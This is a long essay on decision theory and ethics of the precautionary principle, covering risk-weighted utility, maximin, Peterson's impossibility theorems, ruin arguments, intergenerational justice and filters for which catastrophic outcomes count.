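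Buchak also describes a start-up job with a 20 per cent chance of an outcome worth 1, a 50 per cent chance of 4, a 29 per cent chance of 6 and a 1 per cent chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01. With r(p) = p², its risk-weighted value is 1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1, or about 3.10. A cautious person would turn the job down for a safe one worth 3.5, but a person who maximises expected utility would take it.

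Maximin is the extreme case in which r is 0 for every probability below 1, so only the guaranteed minimum counts. Buchak thinks many attitudes to risk are reasonable, but that someone with a 98 per cent chance of succeeding in music who still chose law would be too cautious. A follower of maximin has no reason to prefer music even then, because failure is possible in both careers and worth 0 in each.

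A common objection is that caution about single choices adds up to a bad policy over a lifetime. Someone who uses r(p) = p² and values each dollar equally prefers a certain $4 to a coin toss for $10, which they value at $2.50. Turning down a hundred such tosses would probably give up about $100 in total. Buchak replies that people should evaluate whole series of choices together. A hundred tosses almost always bring close to $500, and the same cautious person values the series at about $472, more than the certain $400. The caution makes a large difference only to choices that don't repeat, such as climate policy.

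In a simplified version of that choice, drastic climate change has a utility of 0 under every policy, and policies differ in how likely they make it and in how good the outcome is if it doesn't happen. A cautious policy leaves a 5 per cent chance of it and otherwise yields 8, while a permissive policy leaves a 20 per cent chance and otherwise yields 10. Expected utility favours the permissive policy, by 8 to 7.6. With r(p) = p², the cautious policy wins by 7.22 to 6.4. Maximin can't separate the two, because both have a worst outcome of 0. The worst-case test with a fixed floor can't separate them either, so people who want to reduce the chance of a catastrophe they can't rule out need a rule that takes account of likelihood.

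The two defences of pessimism can recommend different choices when evidence improves. Buchak compares them in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023). Ambiguity-averse people decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable because they don't know them exactly. Risk-avoidant people give worse scenarios more weight even when they do. Suppose a ban on some technology is worth 7 for certain, while allowing it is worth 10, or 0 if there is a disaster. If the probability of disaster lies between 5 and 35 per cent, an ambiguity-averse government uses the 35 per cent figure, values permission at 6.5 and imposes the ban. If researchers then establish that the probability is 20 per cent, the value of permission rises to 8 and the government lifts the ban. A risk-avoidant government that weights the good outcome by the square of its probability, r(p) = p², values permission at 6.4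 when the probability of disaster is 20 per cent, so it keeps the ban.

Buchak argues that risk avoidance is a better foundation than ambiguity aversion for both the precautionary principle and Rawls's theory of justice, because it identifies the ethical facts that should matter to their defenders. The choice of foundation can change the conclusion about justice. Buchak had used risk avoidance behind the veil of ignorance to defend a position between Harsanyi's utilitarianism and Rawls's absolute priority for the worst-off. Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, finds that ambiguity aversion in the same setting supports a version of egalitarianism instead.

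### Peterson's impossibility theorems

In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, the philosopher Martin Peterson (2006) proves two impossibility theorems showing that a precautionary decision rule cannot be combined with certain other reasonable demands on choice. He concludes that no version of the precautionary principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. By "fatal" he means only bad enough to call for precaution, and the boundary may be vague. The rules he considers compare how likely outcomes are without giving them numerical probabilities.

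The first theorem concerns the principle that we should prefer the option less likely to be fatal, and treat two options as equally good if they are equally likely to be fatal. Suppose two chemicals each carry a 10 per cent chance of disaster. A disaster with the first would probably kill a thousand people but might kill a million, while a disaster with the second would more likely kill a million. The principle treats the chemicals as equally good. But Peterson also requires that, other things being equal, a bad outcome should be as unlikely as possible, which favours the first chemical. A defender can avoid the conflict by dropping the claim that equally likely disasters make two options equally good, and few people would object to that change.

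The second theorem is harder to escape, because Peterson weakens the principle as far as he can. As Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets it out, four conditions contradict one another:

- Precaution: choosers prefer the option less likely to be fatal, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough.
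- Trade-offs: if a worse non-fatal outcome becomes likelier at the expense of a better one, some non-negligible fall in the likelihood of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
- Dominance: choosers never prefer an option to another that is at least as good in every state.
- Ordering: choosers can compare any two options, and their preferences are transitive.

Peterson calls the condition about trade-offs "Archimedean". Suppose a new pesticide makes both a mass poisoning and a bumper harvest more likely than the old one does. If trade-offs are possible at all, some improvement in the likely harvests should make up for some increase in the danger. But once the increase is large enough for precaution to apply, the chooser must prefer the old pesticide, however good the likely harvests are with the new one.

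Boyer-Kassem first replies that Peterson assumes better information than people have when they most need precaution. Comparing the likelihoods of outcomes requires a list of them. Many writers apply the precautionary principle especially when that list is incomplete, as it was before anyone knew that chlorofluorocarbons destroy the ozone layer. So even if Peterson's theorem were sound, it would apply only when the list is complete.

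In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson (2018) thinks people can compare likelihoods even when they know quite little. A government considering whether to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight might have no accurate model of all the effects. It could still judge that doing so would reduce the likelihood of a warming catastrophe by more than it would increase the likelihood of some unforeseen disaster. Stefánsson accepts that his results don't apply to someone unable or unwilling to make any such comparison, but he believes people are almost never in that position.

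Boyer-Kassem's second reply is that nobody who accepts the precautionary principle should accept the condition about trade-offs. The principle rests on the idea that some outcomes are too bad for any benefit to outweigh. This makes fatal and non-fatal outcomes incommensurable, meaning that no common scale of value settles how much of one would make up for the other. He also thinks it may be unfair to balance economic gains in one place against lives lost in another. Daniel Steel had objected more narrowly that people who reason without numbers can only decide arbitrarily which changes in likelihood exactly offset each other.

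Boyer-Kassem also criticizes Peterson's version of precaution for comparing only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. In his example, a repair team can approach a nuclear leak in two ways. Suppose, for illustration, that the first approach kills the team in any of five possible conditions at the plant, each with a probability of about 10 per cent, and the second kills it in one condition with a probability of 20 per cent. Peterson's principle recommends the first approach because 10 is less than 20, although that approach has about a 50 per cent chance of killing the team. Merging the five conditions into one reverses the recommendation.

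Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, tries to show that replies like these don't remove the problem. He allows that some events may not be comparable in likelihood, and some options may not be comparable in value. He drops dominance and ordering. All he assumes about choice is that at least one available option is acceptable, which doesn't require the chooser to rank the options.

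Stewart then replaces Peterson's condition about trade-offs with a much weaker one. It requires only that there be at least one pair of options, X and Y, where Y is acceptable despite being sufficiently more likely than X to lead to catastrophe. Both options must have the same possible outcomes, with exactly one catastrophic and none negligibly unlikely. Stewart's version of precaution never allows choosing Y in such a pair, so it contradicts this condition. The argument doesn't depend on one change exactly offsetting another, which answers Steel's objection. Stewart's version of precaution also covers only options with one catastrophic outcome each and counts every state that leads to that outcome, so the nuclear leak is not a counterexample.

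The impossibility result is less damaging than its name suggests, because a defender of the principle can deny that any such pair exists. But then no improvement in the other outcomes, however large, could justify a sufficient increase in the chance of catastrophe, even from 1 per cent to 2 if that counts as sufficient. A defender who finds this too strict has to accept some trade-offs and give up the principle as Peterson and Stewart state it.

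The two obvious ways of softening the principle also have problems. Stefánsson first considers ignoring small differences in catastrophic risk. A planner could then accept a long series of changes, each of which brings a benefit and adds too little danger to count. By the end, the total danger has grown enough to matter, so the planner must prefer the starting point to the final option despite having preferred each new option to the one before it, which makes the planner's preferences intransitive.

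The alternative is to ignore catastrophic risks below some threshold. Stefánsson proves that this can make a planner's overall ranking conflict with its rankings of the parts. For example, the planner may approve a hundred products one at a time, each with a risk below the threshold, but reject all hundred as a package. To avoid the conflict, the planner would have to evaluate every policy it will ever consider in a single decision, which isn't feasible.

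Peterson's theorems do not apply to maximin, because maximin violates even the weak form of precaution in the second theorem. This is unattractive, since a follower of maximin treats two options with the same worst outcome as equally good, even if that outcome has a 1 per cent chance under one and a 99 per cent chance under the other. To combine caution with trade-offs, Stewart suggests first keeping only the options that maximise expected utility on at least one probability assignment the evidence allows, then choosing cautiously among them.

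### What the worst-case rule gives up

Stewart lets the chooser weigh benefits before turning to the worst case. Sunstein also wants regulators to consider benefits, but he thinks they can do so without probabilities. He asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it.

In one example, a new technology might bring either $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million. Someone following maximin would ban it, but a country that can easily absorb the loss has little reason to. Maximin would look more attractive if the possible loss were much larger.

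This method requires the regulator to know roughly how much better or worse one outcome is than another, not just how they rank. It may therefore fail where Boyer-Kassem's worry about incommensurable outcomes is strongest, such as when regulators must compare deaths in a pandemic with the losses from a long lockdown. Sunstein acknowledges this limit but thinks regulators can usually make the comparison.

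The total cost of precaution, which Bishop left open for endangered species, is also a problem for maximin. Sunstein imagines a society facing at least ten potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability and as many others that would be very bad but not catastrophic, some with a 90 per cent chance of happening. Removing any hazard is expensive. A society that follows maximin pays to remove the potential catastrophes first and may have no money left to prevent the almost certain harms.

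He thinks regulators seldom face complete uncertainty. They can often say that the probability of a catastrophe is, for example, above 1 per cent and below 5. Sometimes they don't need probabilities at all. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth adopting whatever the probabilities. But he allows that complete uncertainty does arise in exotic cases, and that people now live with some of them. For example, he sees no basis for choosing between 10 per cent and 60 per cent as the probability that artificial intelligence will cause horrific harm within 50 years.

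For such cases, Sunstein finds maximin most attractive when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and caution doesn't require giving up too much. These conditions are close to Gardiner's, but Sunstein adds that regulators should also consider the best cases, since a new technology may bring near-miraculous benefits. Where the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he considers strong protective measures reasonable, and he accepts that people will sometimes take too many. His own example of the society that spends everything on possible catastrophes is a reason to worry more about such excess than he does.

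Sunstein finds some indirect support for a compromise in experiments on fairness by the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer. Asked to choose a principle for distributing goods, most participants rejected both Rawls's principle and the plain maximisation of average welfare. They preferred to guarantee everyone a decent minimum and then maximise the average. Applied to risk, this would mean ruling out options whose worst case falls below a fixed floor, then choosing among the rest by expected value. However, the participants were dividing up goods and didn't have to decide which imagined disasters could push someone below the floor.

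## Moral arguments: ruin, irreversibility and risks imposed on others

The participants in those experiments chose for a group they belonged to. Officials who approve a pesticide or a power station mostly put other people at risk, including people not yet born. Some philosophers therefore defend precaution as a duty to those people, regardless of whether a rational person would take the gamble.

### Jonas on gambling with humanity

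Many scholars trace the theory behind the precautionary principle to the philosopher Hans Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. Jonas had written in a 1972 essay, *Technology and Responsibility*, that earlier moral thinkers assumed that the human condition was fixed and that human action had a narrow range. Modern technology can change the whole planet, and the people who use it can do far more than they can predict. Jonas thought they had a duty to seek knowledge that matched their power.

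Two of his rules apply when people lack that knowledge. One is that nobody may ever stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole" on an action (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith*). The other, the "heuristic of fear", is to give pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones.

The ban on staking humanity can guide a choice only if at least one available option does not put humanity at stake. Suppose a government is considering building rockets that could push an asteroid off course. They might prevent an impact that would kill everyone, but someone could also use them to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. Humanity is at stake whether or not the government builds them, so the ban forbids both choices. The government has to ask which danger is greater or has more evidence behind it, and the ban does not provide a way to compare them.

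The objection to the heuristic of fear is that it biases belief. John Harris and Søren Holm argued in 2002 that people who systematically discount evidence of safety form distorted beliefs, which hold back science and may do more harm than good in the long run. In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik imagines two new pesticides, each tested in one preliminary study. The first looks very likely to cause cancer, and the second shows no sign of it. A regulator who assumes the worst about anything unproven has to restrict both equally and ignore the only available evidence.

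The usual reply separates what people believe from how they act. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Stephen John distinguishes ordinary science, which aims at truth, from regulatory science, which aims to reduce harm. Researchers try hardest to avoid reporting an effect that doesn't exist, but regulators may have more reason to fear missing one that does. Regulators can therefore treat a substance as dangerous without believing that it is. Toxicologists do something similar when they set a dose for humans by dividing the dose that animals tolerate, usually by 100.

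Despite his impossibility theorems, Martin Peterson defends a precautionary principle for beliefs. He thinks decision-makers should seek beliefs that are likely to protect health, and that it matters less whether those beliefs are true. This gives up the separation, so Harris and Holm's objection applies again, at least to the decision-makers.

The toxicologists' method avoids Tomasik's problem too. If animals tolerate 50 milligrams of one substance and 5 of another, dividing by 100 gives limits of 0.5 and 0.05 milligrams, and the more dangerous substance still gets the stricter limit. But the method needs a measured result to scale down, and nobody has one for human extinction, the outcome Jonas most wanted to prevent.

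### Ruin and repeated gambles

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, give a mathematical reason for treating extinction differently from other losses. They compare extinction to a gambler's ruin. A gambler who loses part of a fortune may win it back, but one who loses everything can't keep playing. They think the precautionary principle should be decisive only when ruin threatens on a very large scale, such as the end of humanity or of all life. For example, there was a case for caution about cigarettes before the evidence was conclusive, but they would let people weigh it against other considerations.

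Suppose each gamble has a chance p of ruin, and the gambles are independent. The chance of ruin somewhere in n gambles is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Anyone who keeps taking the same risk of ruin will almost certainly be ruined in the end. If each gamble carries a one in ten thousand chance of ruin, the total chance is about 1 per cent after 100 gambles, 9.5 per cent after 1,000, 63 per cent after 10,000 and 99.3 per cent after 50,000.

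This doesn't make a single gamble any worse. A society that took the risk once and then stopped would have a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving it. Even endless repetition need not lead to ruin if the gambles get safer. If the chance of ruin halves each time, the total chance never exceeds 0.02 per cent.

Taleb and colleagues reply that if one such gamble is reasonable, so is the next. That is true for people who judge each gamble separately, but a society could limit the total risk. If it accepted a 1 per cent chance of ruin overall, it could take 100 of these gambles and then refuse the rest. But once it had survived all 100, the next gamble would be no more dangerous than the first, and people who wanted its benefits would ask why the society should stop.

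Taleb and colleagues also have an argument against the single gamble. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over the time it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so they treat its harm as infinite, and any chance of it then outweighs every finite benefit. This is the weakest step in their case. If ruin is infinitely bad, a one-in-a-million chance of it is as bad as an even chance, so people who can't eliminate the risk have no reason to reduce it. Followers of maximin have the same problem. The method also makes some benefits infinite, although Taleb and colleagues assume gains must be finite. For example, a vaccine that eliminates a disease for good prevents harm at every future time.

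To avoid forbidding everything, they treat some risks as practically zero. They include ordinary natural variation in this group, arguing that the Earth has survived trillions of such variations a day for three billion years. They call the remaining risks genuine. They think scientists can tell whether a harm could spread through a connected system, even without knowing exactly what the harm would be. On these grounds they would severely restrict genetically modified crops, but they regard the dangers of nuclear energy as more limited and better understood.

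The NESS (2014), a website run by scientific sceptics, called Taleb and colleagues' argument mathematically rigorous but too absolute, and biologically naive. The complaint about biology matters because the argument relies so heavily on the possibility of spread. A crop's ability to spread means that any harm it did could be widespread, but it is not evidence that the crop is harmful.

### Choices that people can't undo

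In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that a reversible option has extra value when people are uncertain now but may learn more later. This is a more modest argument about irreversible harm, since it doesn't require anything to be infinitely bad.

Suppose a government can clear a rainforest for a gain of 10. Researchers will soon find out whether the standing forest is worth 16 or nothing, and each is equally likely. If the government must make a final decision today, it will clear the forest, because keeping it is worth only 8 on average. If the government can wait at no cost, it will keep the forest if it turns out to be worth 16 and clear it otherwise, for an average of 13. Waiting is therefore worth 3 more than clearing the forest today, even to a government with no aversion to risk.

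Unlike Jonas's ban, this calculation uses probabilities, and it can also count against waiting. The economists Chisholm and Clarke, who defended minimax regret, point out that delay is sometimes the irreversible choice. Greenhouse gases that countries emit while they wait for better evidence stay in the atmosphere for a century or more.

### Justice between generations

Many of the people who cause climate change will be dead before the worst of it arrives. In *Runaway climate change*, McKinnon (2009) asks what justice requires of them and compares two possible mistakes. In "Unnecessary Expenditure", people pay for precautions against a climate catastrophe that would not have happened. In "Methane Nightmare", they take no precautions, and survival on Earth becomes very difficult or impossible. She considers such a catastrophe scientifically plausible, although nobody can say how probable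 it is.

Her "playing safe" argument relies on Rawls's priority for the worst-off and on his view that justice extends across generations. The worst-off people in Methane Nightmare would be far worse off than anyone in Unnecessary Expenditure, so justice requires the precautions. This follows only if the worst-off have absolute priority over everyone else, which many people deny. Like Gardiner's argument about climate change, hers also fails if people could pay for the precautions and suffer the catastrophe anyway.

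McKinnon regards her "strains of commitment" argument as more fundamental because it doesn't depend on how a society should distribute advantages. She argues that people may not impose on later generations conditions that they could not agree to live under themselves. Life in Methane Nightmare would be so harsh that justice would no longer be possible, whereas wasting money would not have that effect.

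The weak point in McKinnon's argument is the step from rejecting the conditions to rejecting a risk of them. Patients who would never agree to die on the operating table still agree to operations that carry a small chance of death. If runaway warming were known to be extremely unlikely, later generations might accept the risk in return for greater wealth. The argument is therefore strongest when nobody can show that the risk is small.

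*Climate Change and the Threat of Disaster* (Rendall 2011) defends precaution while still taking probability into account. Rendall thinks most people can agree that minimising expected deprivation is important. By that standard, any significant risk of catastrophe carries great weight, because there may be a vast number of future generations.

### Rights on both sides

The philosopher Simon Caney based his argument on human rights, in *Climate change and the future* (2009). He held that governments should respond to climate change exactly as they would if they knew the harm was certain. Mintz-Woo (2016), in *A New Defence of Probability Discounting*, sets out four conditions that, in Caney's view, together justify this:

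- Climate change brings a high probability of severe threats to many people's fundamental rights, and a possibility of even more catastrophic ones.
- Affluent people can avoid high emissions without losing any of their own human rights.
- The risks fall disproportionately on people who already suffer violations of their rights.
- The benefits of high emissions go almost entirely to the affluent.

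Mintz-Woo objects that these conditions would also forbid driving. Cars kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States, and people could give up driving without losing any human right. Pedestrians and cyclists, who are more likely to be poor, are the most exposed. Caney had tried to exempt driving by arguing that non-drivers also benefit from it, for instance through fresh food in shops and visits from relatives. Mintz-Woo answers that the people most at risk from climate change also benefit from affluent countries' emissions. For example, Bangladesh sells clothing on world markets, and the same transport networks carry mosquito nets and vaccines to poor countries.

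The comparison with driving is not quite fair to Caney. Road deaths meet the first half of his opening condition, but driving has no equivalent of the even greater catastrophe in the second half, except through its contribution to climate change. The point about nets and vaccines is harder to answer, because it means refraining can threaten rights too.

Caney's argument requires people to choose an option that avoids any plausible violation of rights. If steep cuts in transport left children without vaccines, there might be no such option. *Climate Change, Fundamental Interests, and Global Justice* makes this criticism of approaches based on fundamental interests, which are difficult to apply when some of those interests require one action and others the opposite. Treating every plausible violation as certain doesn't solve this problem, because a remote chance of famine for two million people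 would then outweigh a nearly certain famine for one million.

The rights argument holds if affluent countries can make the cuts and still protect poor people from the cost, as Caney believes they can. If they can't, governments have to weigh one threat to rights against another. *Climate Change, Fundamental Interests, and Global Justice* proposes weighing total welfare alongside priority for the worse off and fairness to people who have had bad luck, and still favours aggressive cuts in emissions.

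Mintz-Woo also gives a moral reason for taking account of probability. Someone who calls in sick is responsible for the extra work this gives a colleague, less responsible for the colleague missing dinner with her wife as a result, and even less for whatever follows from that. If responsibility shrinks as consequences become harder to foresee, people can justifiably give less weight to the ones they think less probable. This is convincing for the missed dinner, but less so when people don't know about a danger because they never looked, since a company could then reduce its responsibility by not testing its products.

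### Consent to risk

Cost-benefit analysts usually add up gains and losses without asking who gains and who loses. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson objects to this and to ignoring whether people chose a risk or had it imposed on them. Requiring consent from everyone exposed would be the simplest remedy, but as Hansson has also pointed out, it would give each person a veto and stop every large project. Somebody living near a proposed airport or dam would always refuse, and a single resident could block a flood barrier that protected the whole town.

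Caney's defence of driving suggests that people may instead impose risks on one another if the risks belong to a fair arrangement that benefits everyone exposed to them. Non-drivers never agreed to the arrangement, so we can claim at most that they would have good reason to agree. Requiring a benefit for everyone exposed still rules out some projects, such as dumping one town's waste on another that gets nothing in return. The requirement is less helpful with extinction, because nobody would survive to be compensated.

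Communities can also ask for actual agreement through a vote or public inquiry. The Wingspread participants wanted decisions to be open, informed and democratic, and to include the people who might be affected. But people who lose a vote have not consented, and neither have foreigners or future generations. The same problem arises when a few companies develop advanced AI.

The philosopher Christian Munthe argues that a decision is responsible if the people who made it could still defend it after it turned out badly, given what they knew at the time. He concludes that governments need policies with a proper degree of precaution rather than a precautionary principle.

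### The duty not to harm

Governments may have a special reason for caution even when most citizens accept a risk. In 2007 Stephen John argued that a government's duty not to harm its population overrides its duty to do good. On this view, a regulator who approves a dangerous drug does something worse than one who blocks a useful drug, even if the two decisions lead to the same number of deaths.

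The argument assumes that the approval harms people while the ban only fails to benefit them. Patients dying because a regulator banned a drug could reasonably say that the ban harmed them, since the government stopped a willing seller from supplying it. Whether the ban counts as a harm depends on the baseline, as it did for the crop laboratory.

An absolute duty not to harm would also have consequences that are hard to accept. Suppose a vaccine kills one person and saves 1,000 for every million who receive it. A government that could never cause harm for the sake of a benefit would have to withhold it. The duty is more plausible if it only gives extra weight to the harm a government causes. If a death that the government causes counts as much as ten that it fails to prevent, the vaccine is still justified, but one that killed 200 people to save 1,000 would not be.

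To apply such a weight, a government has to estimate how likely the harms are, and it may not be able to do this well for a possible catastrophe. Anton Petrenko and Dan McArthur argue that it can often act without a good estimate. They start from the principle that governments may restrict people's liberty to prevent harm to others. The more severe the harm, the less probable it has to be to justify a restriction, and for the gravest harms they think probability becomes almost irrelevant as long as the harm is scientifically plausible. A government that follows them still has to decide which harms are plausible.

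## Which outcomes count: mere possibilities, real possibilities and foreseeable ones

Petrenko and McArthur's demand for scientific plausibility is an outcome filter, meant to separate real possibilities from mere ones. Henry Shue calls such a filter the "anti-paranoia requirement", as the philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* (2021). A mere possibility is an outcome that nobody can rule out but that no evidence specifically supports. A real possibility has enough evidence or a well enough understood mechanism behind it to deserve weight in a decision, even if nobody knows its probability.

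### A catastrophe on each side

Neil Manson, who divided the precautionary principle into three parts, also showed what happens without such a requirement. He considered a "catastrophe principle", which calls for precautions against any activity that might, for all anyone knows, end in catastrophe. Turner and Hartzell compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal suffering. The usual reply is that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe only to protect themselves. Manson raised a similar objection to the catastrophe principle, that any precaution might also lead to a catastrophe in the long run.

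The crop laboratory example shows the effect on a worst-case rule. Opponents of the laboratory fear the runaway organism in state D. Supporters can respond by proposing a state G, in which a blight from abroad does the same damage unless the laboratory exists to stop it.

| | A: nothing goes wrong | B: accident | C: outside threat | D: speculative runaway | G: speculative blight | Worst outcome |
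|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the project | +40 | −30 | −20 | −10,000 | 0 | −10,000 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 | −80 | 0 | −10,000 | −10,000 |

The two options now have the same worst outcome. Maximin ranks them equal, the worst-against-worst standard permits both, and a floor of −50 permits neither. The state-by-state standard still rejects the laboratory. Ordinary figures, such as the 80 that the country might lose to a foreign disease, no longer affect a choice based on worst outcomes. Breaking the tie by comparing second-worst outcomes would favour the laboratory (−30 against −80), but its opponents could remove that advantage by imagining another disaster.

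Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, finds a similar problem with real hazards. American officials disagreed about whether to lower the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. On the most pessimistic estimate, keeping the old limit would cause over 100 deaths a year. But the new limit would cost over $200 million a year, and spending on that scale makes people poorer, which may damage their health. Sunstein thinks it could cause as many as 30 deaths. Similarly, a country that bans nuclear power avoids reactor accidents but probably burns more coal. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein writes that a principle requiring regulators to avoid every course that might do serious harm "leads in no directions at all", because it rules out both acting and leaving things alone.

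Filtering out implausible outcomes can meet Manson's objection but not Sunstein's. The principle Sunstein attacks already requires a minimum of scientific plausibility, and the deaths on both sides meet that requirement. Steel agrees that an evidential threshold is not enough, because the harms from a precaution may meet it too. On the arsenic figures, however, only some worst-case rules leave no acceptable option. A rule that allows no deaths excludes both limits, while maximin favours the stricter one, because 30 deaths are better than 100.

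Some defenders reply that a precaution is always against something in particular. Per Sandin gives the example, discussed by Steel, of giving patients antibiotics before surgery. Sandin considers this a precaution against infection and treats the danger of breeding resistant bacteria as a separate matter. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall also ties the precautionary principle to context and thinks people have to work out its meaning case by case. Steel finds Sandin's reply unconvincing, because doctors deciding how to prescribe antibiotics have no good reason to ignore resistance. Sunstein suspects that the principle often seems workable only because people notice some of the effects and not others.

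Steel relies instead on proportionality, which he divides into two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Versions of the precautionary principle differ in what damage and what evidence they require to justify a precaution. Consistency means that a version can justify a precaution only if the same version doesn't also count against it. Efficiency means that people should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

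In the laboratory case, a version that counts mere possibilities would forbid the project because of D and forbid refraining because of G, so it can't justify either. A version that requires enough evidence to leave only A, B and C still counts against both options if it applies to any loss above 20. If it applies only to losses above 50, it counts only against refraining, and the government should build. With only A, B and C left, no version consistently recommends refraining, so consistency leads to the same choice as maximin. But a weaker evidence requirement that admitted D and excluded G would consistently forbid the project. Steel's requirement removes the contradiction, but the government still has to decide how much evidence an outcome needs.

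### Five filters

People have used at least five conditions to decide whether an outcome counts:

- Physical possibility: the outcome breaks no law of nature.
- Consistency with background knowledge: nothing that the decision-makers know rules the outcome out.
- Scientific plausibility: scientists can give positive reasons to take the outcome seriously, such as a known mechanism that would produce it.
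- Probability cut-off: the outcome is at least as probable as some stated figure, such as one in a million. This figure is a de minimis threshold, after a legal maxim that courts don't concern themselves with trifles.
- Feasible foreseeability: the decision-makers could identify the outcome in advance, with some account of how it would come about, by inquiry within their reach.

Physical possibility depends on the world, while consistency depends on what people know about it, so an outcome can meet one condition without the other. The laws of physics allow a pistol to be loaded, but someone who has just watched a friend unload it knows that it isn't. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson 2005) describes the opposite case, from the early debate about nanotechnology. Critics feared that self-replicating machines too small to see might replace the human race. Nobody knew whether such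 machines could be built, so the fear was consistent with everything people knew, even though some physical limit might have ruled it out.

In *What's the worst case?* (2010), Gregor Betz asks how anyone can justify a claim about what is possible, including a claim to have identified the worst case, when a system such as the global climate is too complicated for reliable probabilities. One way is to show that an outcome is consistent with background knowledge. But the less people know, the fewer outcomes they can rule out, so a government that had done no research would have to count more disasters as possible than one that had done a great deal, whether or not it had evidence for them.

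Scientific plausibility requires a positive argument. Under the philosopher David Resnik's version of the precautionary principle, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people should take reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. Scientists can argue that a threat is plausible because, for instance, it fits with other knowledge or has an analogy or precedent. Resnik insists that this is different from showing that the threat has some minimum probability. A threat can be plausible and still be almost certain not to happen. For example, a large asteroid striking the Earth next year is plausible because astronomers understand how it would happen and know that it has happened before.

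Hopster argues that if people have enough evidence to call an outcome a real possibility, they can also express that evidence as a probability, though perhaps a very rough one. He concludes that Gardiner's condition about probabilities should apply when probabilities are unclear, since realistic outcomes can't lack them entirely. This removes the tension Sunstein saw between Gardiner's conditions. It doesn't refute Resnik, because evidence for an asteroid impact can be excellent and still support only a tiny probability.

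The filters give different verdicts on the same outcomes:

| Outcome | Physically possible? | Consistent with knowledge? | Scientifically plausible? | Above a probability cut-off? | Feasibly foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5G phone networks cause grave harm to health | Yes | Yes, if the claim is vague | No | No | No |
| The West Antarctic ice sheet collapses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes at 1%, unclear at 5% | Yes |
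| A large asteroid strikes next year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the cut-off is very low | Yes |
| Self-replicating nanomachines replace humanity, as seen in 2005 | Unknown | Yes | No | No usable figure | No |
| Chlorofluorocarbons destroy the ozone layer, as seen before anyone knew | Yes | Yes | No | No usable figure | Depends on the inquiry |

The physical possibility and consistency filters exclude very few outcomes. They allow harm from 5G and would probably allow both D and G, so neither can answer Manson's objection. The other filters exclude the 5G claim because, as Hopster says, it doesn't seem to have a credible scientific basis.

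Hopster's main example of a real possibility is the collapse of the ice sheet, which could raise sea levels by about 3.3 metres in the long run. The collapse is probably irreversible past a tipping point, but scientists can't say very precisely when that would be. He imagines them putting the probability that the ice sheet is already unstable at between 1 and 18 per cent. A cut-off of 5 per cent falls inside that range. Hopster would use the top of a range if scientists regard the whole of it as realistic, which raises the question of how to combine a probability with its reliability.

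He also lists considerations for recognising a real possibility: whether scientists understand the mechanism, whether independent lines of evidence support the outcome, how well informed experts are and how far they agree, whether the system tends to produce surprises, and whether anything similar has happened before. None of these is necessary in every case. Damage to the ozone layer had no precedent, and experts could not have agreed about the danger beforehand because none of them had considered it.

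### What the decision-makers could have known

Chlorofluorocarbons were harming the ozone layer before anyone knew that they could, so the harm was possible. Whether the manufacturers could have known this is a separate question, which depends on what chemists could have worked out with the methods and instruments of the time. The first four filters don't test for this. An outcome is feasibly foreseeable if the decision-makers could have identified it, even if they never looked.

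In *Technology and Epistemic Possibility*, Record gives a philosophical account of this kind of knowledge. Record focuses on what particular people can know in practice with the technology available to them, rather than what a being of unlimited intelligence could know in principle. In this account, possibility depends on two practical conditions, responsibility and practicability. Discovering a harm would not be practicable now if only a later generation of instruments could detect it. If a standard test would reveal the harm, discovering it is practicable, and a company can't make it unforeseeable by refusing to run the test.

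This answers the worry that, on Mintz-Woo's view of responsibility, a company could owe less by testing less. But somebody has to decide how much inquiry is feasible, and the answer varies with who is inquiring. A farmer choosing a pesticide can read the label and perhaps ask an adviser. The manufacturer can test the pesticide on animals, and a government can track a whole population's health for years. A cancer it causes might therefore be feasibly foreseeable for the government but not for the farmer.

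The seal failure that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 was foreseeable for Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets' rubber seals, because its own engineers had foreseen it. Six months before the launch, they warned managers that the seals could fail and kill the crew, as the philosopher Huw Price recounts in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). On the eve of the launch they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly, but their managers overruled them. A probability cut-off would have been a less reliable test here. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about one in 100. A cut-off at one in 1,000 would have excluded the disaster on the managers' figure but not on the engineers'.

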